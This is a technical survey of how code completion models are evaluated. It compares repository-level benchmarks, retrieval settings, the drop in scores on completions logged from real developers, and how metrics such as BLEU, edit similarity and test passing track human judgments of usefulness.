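One method follows the import statements at the top of the file and copies the definitions of the classes and functions they name. Another cuts the other files into fragments, uses the last few lines before the gap as a query, and ranks the fragments by their similarity to it. Many studies use BM25 for this, a search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Others use neural models that compare fragments by meaning. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches repeatedly, using the model's first prediction to improve the next query.

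An oracle uses the answer to select the code given to the model as context. No code editor can do this, so an oracle score only estimates how much a model could gain from better retrieval. Studies sometimes use the answer this way without calling the method an oracle. Dai and colleagues, for example, select definitions by analysing the classes, functions and identifiers related to the target line, which a developer would not have written yet.

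Relevant code has to be selected and also fit in the model's input. *VITAL-RAG* (2026) tested one selection method on 16,490 RepoBench tasks. The method selected the fragment labelled as relevant in 64.2% of tasks, but the full fragment fitted within a 4,096-token limit in only 39.6%.

### RepoBench

RepoBench covers Python and Java. Its test code comes from GitHub repositories created between February and August 2023, after the cutoff of The Stack, a public code collection used to train several models. The model must always predict a whole line, and it sees only the code before that line. In some cases, the line is the first in its file to use something imported from the project. In others, it is a later line that does so, where the earlier use may give a hint, or a line that uses nothing from other files.

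In the completion task, the input contains the imported definitions, the file's own import statements and up to 30 preceding lines. One version limits the input to 1,925 tokens and another to 7,685. Liu, Xu and McAuley compare the predicted line with the reference by exact match and edit similarity, following CodeXGLUE.

With the shorter inputs, StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) matched 28.06% of first uses in Python, 37.28% of later uses and 33.86% of lines that needed no other file. Its overall score is 31.67% because half of the cases are first uses. Dai and colleagues, who still used RepoBench in November 2026, took 1,000 cases of each kind. Equal shares like these would raise StarCoder's overall score by 1.4 points, to 33.07%, with no change in the model.

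With the longer inputs, StarCoder scored 26.84% on Python. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 32.13%, compared with 31.31% on the shorter ones. StarCoder led Codex slightly on the shorter inputs but trailed by more than five points on the longer ones, so the ranking of the two models depends on the version. The two versions contain different test cases, so StarCoder's drop does not prove that the extra code lowered its score.

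### CrossCodeEval

CrossCodeEval has 9,928 cases in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#, from repositories created between March and June 2023. To find code that depends on other files, Ding and colleagues replaced each class imported from the project with an empty one and ran a compiler or code checker. Any name that became undefined must have come from another file. They placed the cursor at a random token before that name on the same line and used the rest of the statement as the reference.

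They then removed many of the easier cases. They kept only the first use of each such name in a file and dropped references that appeared word for word elsewhere in the repository. They also dropped every case that StarCoderBase-1B, a small model, completed exactly from the current file alone. That model's score without other files is therefore close to zero by design (0.19% on Python), and the filter may also lower the scores of larger models trained on the same data.

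The scoring program cuts both the prediction and the reference at the end of a statement. In Python, it adds one generated token at a time until the code parses and the next token is a line break. In the other languages, a statement ends at a semicolon or curly bracket. If the program cuts at the first such character, the running example's reference shrinks from `items.size(); i++) {` to `items.size();`. The prediction, now `items.length;`, is still wrong, and its edit similarity falls from 0.70 to 0.54 by the distance formula because the cut removes the matching end of the line. But `items.size(); j++) {`, which increments the wrong variable, would become an exact match.

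### The same model with different context

Ding and colleagues gave StarCoder the same cases with three kinds of input. They added up to five ten-line fragments chosen with BM25, limited to 512 tokens in total, and changed nothing else. The table shows exact match in per cent:

| Input | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 8.82 | 9.96 | 6.35 | 4.47 |
| With fragments similar to the preceding code | 15.72 | 17.48 | 8.31 | 13.57 |
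| With fragments found using the answer | 21.01 | 19.92 | 11.02 | 20.08 |

Ordinary retrieval nearly doubled the Python score and tripled the C# score. On TypeScript, exact match rose by two points but edit similarity fell from 51.22% to 44.87%, so whether retrieval appeared to help depends on the measure.

The paper's case-by-case counts are puzzling. StarCoder completed 235 Python cases correctly from the current file alone. With retrieval, it completed only 43 of those correctly, along with 376 others. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, about 37 would overlap. So little overlap is hard to believe for one model on the same cases, so the two lists of results may have been in different orders. Such an error would not affect the totals in the table.

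RepoBench shows a smaller effect. With an input of up to 6,400 tokens, Codex matched 26.75% of first uses in Python when the input contained only the current file, 28.06% when it also included random fragments from other files, and 32.12% when a neural model chose the fragments. The random result comes from a single run. RepoBench did not remove the cases that a model could solve from the current file alone, so adding other files could improve the score less.

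*How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* ran a much larger comparison in 2026, covering 864 combinations of model, search method, fragment type, fragment size and length of retrieved code. Each prompt included the current file's code before and after the missing part. Average exact match on the Python part of CrossCodeEval was 9.14% without retrieval, 24.21% with whole functions as fragments and 28.40% with overlapping windows of text.

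The study also used RepoEval, a Python benchmark introduced with *RepoCoder*. The corresponding scores for single lines were 43.80%, 51.27% and 56.91%. Increasing the limit on retrieved code from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised RepoEval scores by as much as 4.2 points, whereas changing the search method made a difference of at most 1.11 points. The length of the retrieved code is therefore at least as important to report as the search method.

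### One model on two benchmarks

This study tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model from 2023, on both benchmarks. With overlapping windows, the model averaged 55.17% on RepoEval lines, 44.18% on RepoEval calls to the project's own functions and 29.91% on CrossCodeEval Python. Each average covers the same four search methods, three fragment sizes and three lengths of retrieved code, so most of the 25-point difference between the two line tests must come from the test cases.

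The selection rules explain much of the difference between CrossCodeEval and RepoEval scores. Every CrossCodeEval case requires a name from another file, and its filters removed repeated uses and cases that a small model could solve. RepoEval includes easier lines, as its 43.80% average without retrieval shows. Some of RepoEval's projects were also in public training data, while CrossCodeEval used newer code.

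An average score can hide large differences between tasks. *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026) reports that one model scored 63.1% on RepoEval lines, 52.3% on calls and 9.9% on whole functions. Its overall RepoEval score is 41.7%, which is more than 10 points away from its score on any of the three tasks.

Scores for one model also vary between papers that use the same benchmark. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at 41.1% on CrossCodeEval Python, 11 points above the average in the retrieval study. Its description of the test doesn't give the context length or the retrieval method. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which introduced the model, used BM25 retrieval and only 512 tokens from other files.

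StarCoder2-7B differs in the opposite direction, scoring 10.9% in the IQuest report and 26.88% in the retrieval study. The IQuest figure may reflect a problem with where the output ended or how it was formatted. On TypeScript, StarCoder2-7B has about the same edit similarity as the larger StarCoder2-15B (76.8% against 76.3%), but only about a quarter as many exact matches (6.7% against 24.7%). That would fit predictions that were nearly right but had extra text at the end.

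Studies that use CrossCodeEval don't all use the same set of test cases. The benchmark originally had 2,665 Python cases. *CARET* uses 2,124, and the retrieval study uses 1,937 because the repositories or commits behind the other 27% are no longer public.

### M2RC-Eval and its 18 languages

In *M2RC-EVAL*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) extended repository-level tests to 18 languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Haskell, HTML, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, Lua, Objective-C, PHP, Python, R, Ruby, Rust, Scala and TypeScript. Each language has 500 test cases. To create a gap for the model to fill, they picked a random node in a file's syntax tree and removed the code under it, which could be a single name or a complete statement. No gap is longer than five lines, and 30% are at least two lines long. They discarded cases that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B could complete exactly without seeing other files.

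The model sees the code on both sides of the gap. For retrieval, they ranked ten-line fragments by the share of tokens in common with the query and added them until the whole input reached 4,096 tokens. They also trained each model further on 50,000 files per language. Average exact match over the 18 languages was:

| Model | Current file | With retrieval | With retrieval and training |
|---|---|---|---|
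| Code Llama-7B | 19.4% | 20.2% | 41.9% |
| StarCoder-7B | 21.0% | 24.1% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.6% | 25.1% | 46.8% |

Training helped far more than retrieval. One likely reason is that the training gaps followed the syntax tree, as the benchmark's do, so the models learned where the gaps end. StarCoder's rate of syntactically valid output rose from 83.9% to 96.9%. On ten of the languages, its exact match rose from about 21% with the current file alone to 45% after training. CodeBLEU rose only from 48.7 to 55.9, so many of the earlier predictions must already have resembled the reference.

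With the current file alone, DeepSeek-Coder's scores ranged from 17.6% on HTML to 29.4% on Go. After training, the range was from 41.6% on Python to 54.4% on C++. With 500 cases per language, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of the languages in the middle is unreliable. The effect of retrieval on individual languages is also uncertain, because DeepSeek-Coder's scores for seven of them are identical with and without retrieval, and the average of the language scores with retrieval does not match the printed average.

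Each gap also has two labels. One gives its depth in the syntax tree, on a scale of ten bands. A node on layer i of a tree with N layers is in band i / (N/10), rounded up, so layer 5 of a 20-layer tree is in band 3. StarCoder did worse on gaps near the top of the tree. Nodes there tend to contain more code, so depth may partly be a measure of length. Exact match also fell as gaps grew from one line to five.

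The type label puts each gap in one of 11 classes. In the running example, `items` alone would count as "identifier and scope", and the whole loop as "control flow structure". StarCoder did worst on "special language structure", which includes lambda expressions (short unnamed functions) and pattern matching. It did best on identifiers, although they were among the harder items in the earlier token-level results. Here an identifier gap can be a single name with code on both sides, while the other classes often require several tokens in a row.

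Longer inputs raised scores here as well. On the validation cases, the trained StarCoder scored 31.1% with 512 tokens of input, 35.6% with 1,024, 39.0% with 2,048 and 44.4% with 4,096.

### Ranking names in Pharo

Repository information can also help completion tools that don't use a language model. *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo* tested the completion engine of Pharo, a language and programming environment descended from Smalltalk, on 219 packages from five projects. The standard engine treats class names from all packages alike. The improved version looks first in the current package and then in that package's dependencies.

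Using the current package's dependencies to suggest names raised mean reciprocal rank (MRR) after three typed characters from 0.20 to 0.44 for class names and from 0.10 to 0.41 for method names. Adding indirect dependencies brought in more candidates but usually ranked class names slightly worse. The benchmark favours the new method because it works out the dependencies from finished code, whereas a developer may want a class from a package that the current one does not use yet. Benchmarks that follow import statements have the same problem when the finished file already imports what the missing line needs.

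The study does not compare its scores with those of other completion systems, arguing that a fair comparison would require a shared benchmark, identical completion targets, comparable project structures and equivalent assumptions about the running system. RepoBench and CrossCodeEval have different completion targets, because RepoBench removes a line and CrossCodeEval removes the rest of a statement. The Pharo scores are even less comparable, since they are mean reciprocal ranks (MRRs) and the engine only has to finish a name whose first letters are given.

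Testing the same programming language does not make studies comparable either. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also tests completion in Pharo, but it has a language model fill gaps in methods that developers had changed. The study does control context well, since each of its 2,185 tasks appears with all four kinds of context. The researchers excluded any task for which one of these contexts exceeded 8,000 tokens.

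### Exact-match scores published in 2026

Papers from 2026 still report exact match on these benchmarks, often for models that are one to three years old:

| Model | Test | Exact match | Code from other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1-40B | CrossCodeEval, four languages | 57.8% | length and method not given |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CrossCodeEval, four languages | 57.1% | length and method not given |
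| Seed-Coder-8B | RepoEval, lines | 58.9% | 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, four search methods |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RepoEval, lines | 56.4% | 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, four search methods |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CrossCodeEval, Python | 29.9% | 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, four search methods |

The first two rows come from the IQuest report and the others from the retrieval study, which averages over its settings for overlapping windows. IQuest's 0.7-point lead over Qwen depends on how the scores are averaged. Its 57.8% is consistent with an average weighted by the number of cases in each language, whereas Qwen's 57.1% is the plain mean of its four language scores. The lead would be 0.9 points if both scores were plain means and 1.8 if both were weighted.

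### From matching text to running code

Many repository-level studies now score completions by running tests. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) runs tests at every level from local completion to whole repositories, and adds more where the existing ones leave too much of the code unexecuted. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) compares retrieval methods by pass@1 and pass@3. It also measures how many of the reference's dependencies the generated code uses, which exact match would measure only indirectly.

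Studies of short completions have moved less fully from comparing text to running code. *Green AI* took 2,100 next-line cases from RepoBench, which compares text instead of running code. *Delulu* (2026) reports both exact match and pass@1 for 11 models that fill gaps in code. Its exact match requires every byte to agree, but for some models it first cuts the output to the same number of lines as the reference, a number that would not be available in an editor.

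The IQuest report scores base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, by exact match and edit similarity on CrossCodeEval. It scores its finished models by running the code they generate, and reports results such as 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real repositories so that their tests pass. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 appear in the comparisons with the finished models but not in the CrossCodeEval table.

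## How far do scores fall on completions logged from real developers?

The gaps that researchers mask in finished code may differ from the places where developers use completion. Three studies, from 2019, 2020 and 2024, each tested its models on both masked code and completions recorded in developers' editors. In most of their comparisons, scores were between a third and a little over half lower on the recorded completions. Each study used a different score and different code, so there is no single correction factor to apply to other results.

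### Visual Studio: other gaps in the same files

Hellendoorn and colleagues studied 15,245 logged completions. For each one, a recording tool in Visual Studio had saved a snapshot of the C# file, and each model had to predict the name the developer had accepted. The recordings cover about two weeks for each developer.

For comparison, the researchers removed another token at random from the same file and had the models predict that instead. They ran this simulation ten times and averaged the results. Both tests therefore used the same developer, project and file state, and differed only in the missing token.

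The table shows mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for identifiers, the only tokens for which these developers had used completion:

| Model | Random identifiers | Accepted completions |
|---|---|---|
| Static n-gram | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Dynamic n-gram | 67.4% | 43.5% |

The static model scored poorly on both random identifiers and accepted completions. The dynamic model, which also learns from the developer's own files, scored 24 points lower on accepted completions than on random identifiers. Learning from those files added about 52 points on random identifiers but only 29 on accepted completions. One likely reason is that a random identifier often repeats a nearby name, such as the loop counter `i` in the running example, while developers more often ask for a name they have not just typed. A comparison using only static models would have missed nearly all of the drop.

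On the accepted completions, the dynamic model ranked the right name first in 32.7% of cases and in the top ten in 63.6%. A recurrent neural network, an older type of language model that processes tokens in sequence, reached an MRR of 21.5%. Its fixed vocabulary seriously limited it, since nearly half of the accepted names had not occurred in its training data. Letting it learn from each test file raised its MRR to just 22.2%, because it could learn new patterns but not new words.

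The averages also hide how developers spent their time. Half of the completions took less than 0.93 seconds, but the mean was 2.1 seconds, and the slowest 10% accounted for more than half of all the time spent on completion. Accuracy was lowest on these slow completions. The dynamic model's MRR dropped by more than half for completions that took over three seconds, and developers spent most of their time on completions where its MRR was just 19%.

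Suppose a model gets nine one-second completions right and misses one that takes 11 seconds. Its accuracy is 90%, but the completion it missed took 55% of the developer's time. Researchers cannot detect this effect in masked code because it contains no record of time.

However, a better prediction might not have saved all that time, because a developer may leave the list open for other reasons, such as reading the names of unfamiliar methods. Differences between developers explained more of the variation in duration than any other single factor, and all the recorded factors together explained only 26.3%.

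### Facebook: the better training data depends on the test

Aye, Kim and Li (2020), in *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets*, collected far more logged data, about 3.4 million suggestions that Facebook programmers accepted while working in Hack, a dialect of PHP. They also collected nearly a million files of committed code, which programmers had finished and saved to the company's shared repository.

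They trained identical models on each collection and kept a tenth of each for testing. On committed code, the models predicted randomly chosen identifiers. On the logs, they predicted the accepted suggestion. In both cases they saw up to 100 preceding tokens. The table gives top-1 accuracy:

| Model | Training data | Test on committed code | Test on logged completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | Committed code | 18.3% | 8.1% |
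| n-gram | Logged completions | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Transformer, whole words | Committed code | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| Transformer, whole words | Logged completions | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Transformer, subword tokens | Committed code | 54.2% | 31.2% |
| Transformer, subword tokens | Logged completions | 43.7% | 35.3% |

When trained on committed code, the whole-word Transformer lost 56% of its accuracy on logged completions and the subword version lost 42%. The two losses are similar in percentage points, at 25.9 and 23.0.

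The better training set also depended on the test set. When tested on committed code, the whole-word Transformer scored 46.2% after training on committed code and 31.9% after training on logged completions. When tested on logged completions, it scored 20.3% and 33.1%, respectively. The other two models showed the same reversal. A team that tested only on committed code would therefore have chosen the worse model for its editor.

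The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "12.8% accuracy" from training on logged completions. This means 12.8 percentage points, from 20.3% to 33.1%, which is a relative improvement of 63%. The figure applies only to the whole-word Transformer, as the subword version gained 4.1 points.

Logged completions are recent, while committed code can be many years old. To check whether this explained the gain, Aye and colleagues trained the whole-word Transformer on committed files that programmers had changed in the previous 90 days. It scored 20.6% on the logs, almost the same as when trained on committed code of any age. A version trained on random identifiers from snapshots of unfinished files scored 19.3%. Neither recent code nor unfinished code was enough on its own to produce the gain.

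They then ran two A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a tool. Developers received suggestions ranked by a model trained on committed code, on logged completions or on editor snapshots. The researchers counted how many suggestions each developer accepted per day:

| Model | Committed code | Logged completions | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 17.3 | 18.3 | +5.7% | 0.094 |
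| Transformer, whole words | 18.1 | 19.2 | +6.2% | 0.040 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Researchers often require it to be below 0.05, and only the Transformer result meets that standard. Aye and colleagues call both results significant because they set the limit at 0.10.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest, because the researchers ran both tests until the results reached significance, which makes false positives more likely. The models trained on snapshots changed acceptance by less than 1%, with p-values above 0.8, which fits their poor scores on the logs.

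A later Facebook study suggests that the size of the training effect depends on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model on accepted Hack suggestions. The model scored 34.8% after training on committed code and 36.3% after training on accepted suggestions, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 12.8 in the earlier study. Training on editor snapshots, the worst choice in that earlier study, gave 39.7%. Training on snapshots and then on accepted suggestions gave 41.9%.

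Their model chose from a list of about 100 valid candidates, whereas the earlier models chose from their whole vocabulary. They also split names differently, so we can't tell from the two studies which change mattered. Both studies found that accepted suggestions were useful training data. The later study did not test on committed code, so it provides no second measurement of the drop between test sets.

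### Code4Me: whole lines in 12 languages

In *Language Models for Code Completion* (2024), Izadi, Katzy and colleagues extended the comparison from single names to the rest of a line. They released Code4Me, a free plugin for VS Code and JetBrains editors that added predictions from InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT to the editor's usual list. The plugin requested a completion when the developer pressed a shortcut or typed a trigger, such as `return`, a dot or an opening parenthesis. Typed triggers produced 83.4% of completions.

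Between June 2022 and July 2023, 1,203 people used the plugin. The paper's table lists 606,068 valid completions in 12 languages, but the text gives 1,308,606 for what seems to be the same selection. The researchers excluded cases where the models produced nothing or the developer wrote nothing afterwards.

The researchers had not removed any code, so they had no ready-made reference. They used the line as it stood 30 seconds after the prediction, which the plugin recorded. If a developer accepted `items.length; i++) {` and corrected it within that time, the reference would be `items.size(); i++) {`. If the developer corrected it later, the wrong prediction would become the reference and count as an exact match.

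The paper mainly reports ROUGE-L, a score from research on text summaries. ROUGE-L applies the overlap formula for edit similarity to tokens instead of characters. It is twice the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the combined length of the prediction and the reference.

In the running example, the common sequence has seven tokens: `items`, `.`, `;`, `i`, `++`, `)` and `{`. The prediction has eight tokens and the reference has ten, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 7/18 = 0.78, or 78 on a 0–100 scale. Izadi and colleagues counted subword tokens from InCoder's tokenizer, so their score for this line could differ.

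In live use, most ROUGE-L scores were between 20 and 40. For accepted completions, they were mostly between 50 and 80, so developers often accepted lines that still needed changes. On average, developers accepted 4.91% of the predictions, a rate partly explained by the plugin's predictions appearing alongside those of every other completion tool in the editor.

For the offline comparison, the researchers took open-source files in 12 languages and removed projects that appeared in the models' training data. They masked the rest of a line from about 9,300 random positions and from about 9,250 positions after a trigger:

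| Model | ROUGE-L in live use | ROUGE-L on masked code |
|---|---|---|
| InCoder | no language above 40 | over 60 in its best language |
| UniXcoder and CodeGPT | above 30 in only two languages | above 30 in every language |

Masking code after triggers gave scores similar to masking at random positions, so imitating where the plugin makes requests did not remove the gap between masked code and live use. Masked-code scores for particular triggers were also unreliable guides to live performance. The models did very well after `>` on masked code but not in live use, and InCoder's clear lead after `return` in live use almost disappeared on masked code.

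InCoder ranked first, UniXcoder second and CodeGPT third in both settings, but at Facebook the order of the training sets reversed between the two test sets. One possible reason is that none of the Code4Me models had trained on completion logs, while each Facebook model had trained on data like one of the two test sets. Masked code may therefore be a reasonable way to compare models with similar training data, even when it exaggerates how well they work.

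The Code4Me comparison is less controlled than the one in Visual Studio, because the masked cases came from other projects and other programmers. Its drop in scores combines the effects of different code, different positions and a reference that the developer could still be changing.

### Why logged completions are harder

Developers request completions for a different mix of tokens than a random sample contains. In the Visual Studio data, most completions were method calls, followed by fields, which are values stored in an object. Calls to library methods were about twice as common as in the random sample. Identifiers with simple types, such as numbers and text, made up 12% of the random sample but almost none of the completions, probably because developers can type a name like `i` faster than they can choose it from a list.

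Aye and colleagues found a similar pattern at Facebook. Accepted names averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 12.8 for identifiers in committed code. Names of six characters or fewer made up 17% of accepted suggestions and 28% of committed identifiers. Local variables made up 30% of accepted suggestions, compared with 35% of committed identifiers.

These differences do not explain the whole drop. Method calls in the Visual Studio data were more than twice as hard for the dynamic model to predict when developers had requested them as when a program had chosen them at random. Even identifiers right next to a requested one were easier to predict on average. Researchers therefore can't make masked code realistic just by matching the logs' mix of token types.

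Project-specific names cause much of the difficulty. About half of the names in the Visual Studio completions belonged to types defined in the developer's own project. The dynamic n-gram model had an MRR of 40.5% on these names and 53% on names from C#'s core library. The static model, which was not trained on the projects' code, scored only 4.5% on project names.

At Facebook, the vocabulary of the whole-word Transformer trained on committed code lacked 27.0% of the target names in committed code and 33.9% of those in logged completions. If the model got all of these wrong, its accuracy on the names in its vocabulary was 63% on committed code and 31% on the logs, so missing names account for only a small part of the drop. The subword version could produce almost any name, but its accuracy still fell by 23 points.

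Code in an editor is also unfinished. According to Aye and colleagues, it is much less likely to compile than committed code and contains more temporary debugging lines. A masked file, by contrast, often includes later code that a developer would not have written yet. These differences cannot explain the drop in the Visual Studio study, because both kinds of gap came from the same unfinished files. The one possible exception is that the code right around the cursor was probably newer than the rest.

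Izadi and colleagues examined 1,690 Code4Me requests by hand, from users who had agreed to share their code. In 48% of these, the model only had to finish a line with nothing to the right of the cursor. The other 52% had code to the right, and in about 21% of all requests that code had to change for the prediction to fit. For example, an editor often inserts a closing bracket automatically, so a prediction that includes its own bracket produces one too many. UniXcoder and CodeGPT could not see the code to the right.

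Many requests also came in the middle of a word. If a developer requests a completion after typing `items.si`, the model has to continue with `ze()`. But `size` was probably a single token in its training data, so `si` followed by `ze` rarely appeared there. The random gaps in the Code4Me comparison avoided this problem because they started at spaces.

The reviewers labelled 1,173 predictions for mid-word requests, 482 for too little surrounding code and 135 for spelling mistakes in the developer's own code. In one example, the developer had typed `alphebt` and wanted the rest of a longer name, and all three models got it wrong. But about two thirds of all the labels were for errors by the models, most often wrong variable names, function names or literals.

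### Correct predictions that developers did not accept

In the same sample, 605 predictions matched the reference exactly although the developer had not accepted them. All three models could make a prediction for the same request, so the 605 predictions came from fewer than 605 requests. The developer may have typed the line before noticing the suggestion, or chosen the same code from another tool. In 163 of the 605 cases, the cursor had code to its right, which two of the models could not use.

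An earlier analysis of Code4Me data shows how common this can be. In a bachelor's thesis, *A User Evaluation of UniXcoder Using Statement Completion in a Real-World Setting* (de Weerdt, 2022), 32 Python users received 1,552 predictions over two weeks:

| Predictions | Number | Exact match | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the developer | 200 | 62.5% | 125 |
| Not selected | 1,352 | 16.6% | 224 |
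| All | 1,552 | 22.5% | 349 |

Nearly two thirds of the exact matches were predictions that developers had not selected. A low acceptance rate therefore does not mean that all the unselected predictions were wrong.

In the table, UniXcoder appears to be right on 62.5% of the 200 accepted predictions, almost three times its rate on all cases. Part of the difference is circular, because an accepted prediction becomes the reference if the developer leaves it unchanged for 30 seconds. De Weerdt calls the length of this wait arbitrary.

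### How the old tool shapes the logs

A log of accepted suggestions contains only names that the tool offered. If the editor's list leaves out `size` and the developer types it instead, it doesn't become a test case. This selection favours the tool that produced the log and models that behave like it.

Hellendoorn and colleagues left Visual Studio's own ranking out of their table because the data held only completions that developers had accepted, so the right answer was always among its suggestions. They expected the missing cancelled completions to be no easier for their models, since the models did well and badly on much the same cases as Visual Studio. If that is right, the models' scores across all requests may be even lower than their scores on the accepted ones.

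Scores on logged completions can also be high. Bibaev and colleagues trained a ranking model on 54,540 completion sessions from one week and tested it on 72,131 from another group of users. The model put the selected suggestion first in 87.0% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the editor's existing rules. These scores are far above Facebook's 20% to 35%, largely because the model only has to reorder a list that already contains the answer, often after the developer has typed the first few letters. The existing rules can also influence the logs, because developers may choose a suggestion near the top when one further down would also work.

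Modern tools select cases even more strongly. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that only 31% of the completions generated for JetBrains editors appear on screen and that developers accept 31% of those. A log of accepted completions would therefore cover about 10% of what the model generated. Some completions never appear because the developer has already typed something else, and filters hide others that have a low predicted chance of being useful.

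When JetBrains collects data to train a new filter, it has to switch off the old one, because otherwise the new filter could learn only from examples the old one let through. Switching it off makes completion noticeably worse for users, so there is less of this data. Researchers who test a new model on ordinary logs face the same bias.

It helps to keep rejected suggestions in the test data. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test with equal numbers of accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and cases with no suggestion, in which an AI judge scores the new model's proposals. This balance makes rejections easier to study, but the average score no longer reflects how often each outcome occurs in practice.

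The developers in the logs are a selected sample too. Facebook's data cover one company and one language, and the Visual Studio data cover 66 developers. Only 168 of Code4Me's 1,203 users agreed to share their code, so the explanations for its failures are based on this smaller group.

### No repeat with current models

The models in these comparisons are old. The largest neural network in the Visual Studio study had about 49 million parameters, and InCoder, the strongest Code4Me model, dates from 2022. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a model from 2025 or 2026 on both masked code and logged completions.

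Recent studies only imitate real use. Kumarappan and colleagues tested models on newly written code. Pavlichenko and colleagues used masked code, as did *Evaluating Package-Level Scoping Strategies for Repository-Level Code Completion in Pharo*.

The closest recent comparison measures preference instead of accuracy. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed developers two completions from different models and recorded which one they accepted. It collected 11,604 choices from 1,642 users and ranked ten models. The ranking's correlations with those of three well-known coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Those benchmarks mostly test tasks other than completion, so the result doesn't show how far a score on masked completions would fall.

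The gap could be smaller for current models. They use subword tokens, most can read the code after the cursor, and many editors supply code from other files, which should help with project-specific names. But current models may have memorised some of the public code that researchers mask. That would widen the gap by raising scores on masked code but not on the mostly private code that developers write at work.

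## Do higher scores go with completions that developers find useful?

A completion can save a developer work even if it differs from the stored code, and a match doesn't guarantee that it helped. Researchers have studied how well scores track usefulness by asking programmers to rate code and by recording what users do with suggestions. The ratings agree moderately well with the scores, with BLEU among the weaker scores. There is less evidence from real use, and most of it comes from companies that keep their data private.

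### Human ratings and BLEU

For *Out of the BLEU*, researchers at JetBrains asked programmers to rate Python code that models had written from short descriptions. Ratings ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). One dataset, CoNaLa, consists of Stack Overflow questions, mostly with one-line answers. Five models answered 472 of these questions, and each answer received about 4.5 ratings. The paper reports 12 raters in its introduction but 16 in its method section. In the other dataset, Hearthstone, models turn a card from the computer game of the same name into a Python class. Four people rated the output of two models on 66 cards.

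The table shows the CoNaLa results, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100. ChrF is similar to BLEU but compares sequences of one to six characters instead of tokens.

| Model | BLEU | ChrF | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX with extra training data | 31.5 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| The same, choosing among several answers | 33.1 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
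| Codex | 33.0 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

The last two models are level on BLEU, although the raters scored Codex almost 20 points higher. Useless code can also get a high BLEU score. When the task was to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`, the baseline generated `set(['a','b','b'])`, which has a BLEU of 48 even though it doesn't join any strings.

Five models give only ten pairs to compare. The researchers therefore made variants of each model by replacing 1% to 30% of its answers with better-rated or worse-rated ones, which produced about 3,300 pairs. For each pair they checked whether the metric and the ratings agreed on which model was better, or on there being no significant difference. The table shows how often they disagreed:

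| Metric | CoNaLa, all pairs | CoNaLa, 5 to 10 points apart | Hearthstone, all pairs | Hearthstone, 2 to 4 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 3.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 9.3% | 42.1% | 18.9% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 5.8% | 62.5% | 0% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 12.0% | 45.1% | 24.4% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 4.7% | 33.6% | 3.0% |

METEOR is another translation score, and RUBY compares the structure of programs. The columns for a given distance include only pairs whose scores on that metric differed by a statistically significant amount.

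The paper concludes that a model must lead by at least five points on CoNaLa, or two on Hearthstone, to support a claim that people would prefer it. These thresholds are too low for BLEU. On CoNaLa, the rate of disagreement between BLEU and the raters fell below 5% only for leads of more than ten points. On Hearthstone, the rate was still 27.3% for leads of more than four points. For example, BLEU put one of the two original Hearthstone models significantly ahead, by 74.5 to 69.2, but their human ratings of 68.2 and 65.5 were too close to show which was better.

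Most of BLEU's errors on CoNaLa were failures to distinguish pairs that the raters could tell apart. The method probably exaggerates this, because the researchers used the ratings to choose which answers to replace, so the variants were bound to differ in human ratings. The study also left out exact match and token-level accuracy, and its models wrote code from descriptions instead of completing existing code.

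### Useful code that fails its tests

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked whether programmers value code that doesn't work. They analysed answers from 46 of the 49 programmers they recruited at a large technology company. Each programmer saw 12 HumanEval tasks, each with the correct solution beside one model's attempt, and rated the attempt's accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point, and the effort needed to correct it.

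Of the 213 attempts that failed the tests, 90 (42%) had an average rating of at least "somewhat useful", as did 75 of the 77 that passed. The researchers deliberately included many tasks on which test results and edit similarity disagreed, so some of the failed attempts were unusually close to the correct solution, and the 42% is not a general rate.

Passing the tests had a correlation of 0.62 with rated usefulness, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. Dibia and colleagues then combined the first two:

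combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + edit similarity)

A completion that passes the tests scores 1, and one that fails scores its edit similarity. This combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness. In the running example, the faulty `items.length; i++) {` gets 0.70, and the correct `items.size(); ++i) {` gets 1 instead of its edit similarity of 0.90. The completion `items.size(); j++) {` still gets 0.95, although it increments the wrong variable.

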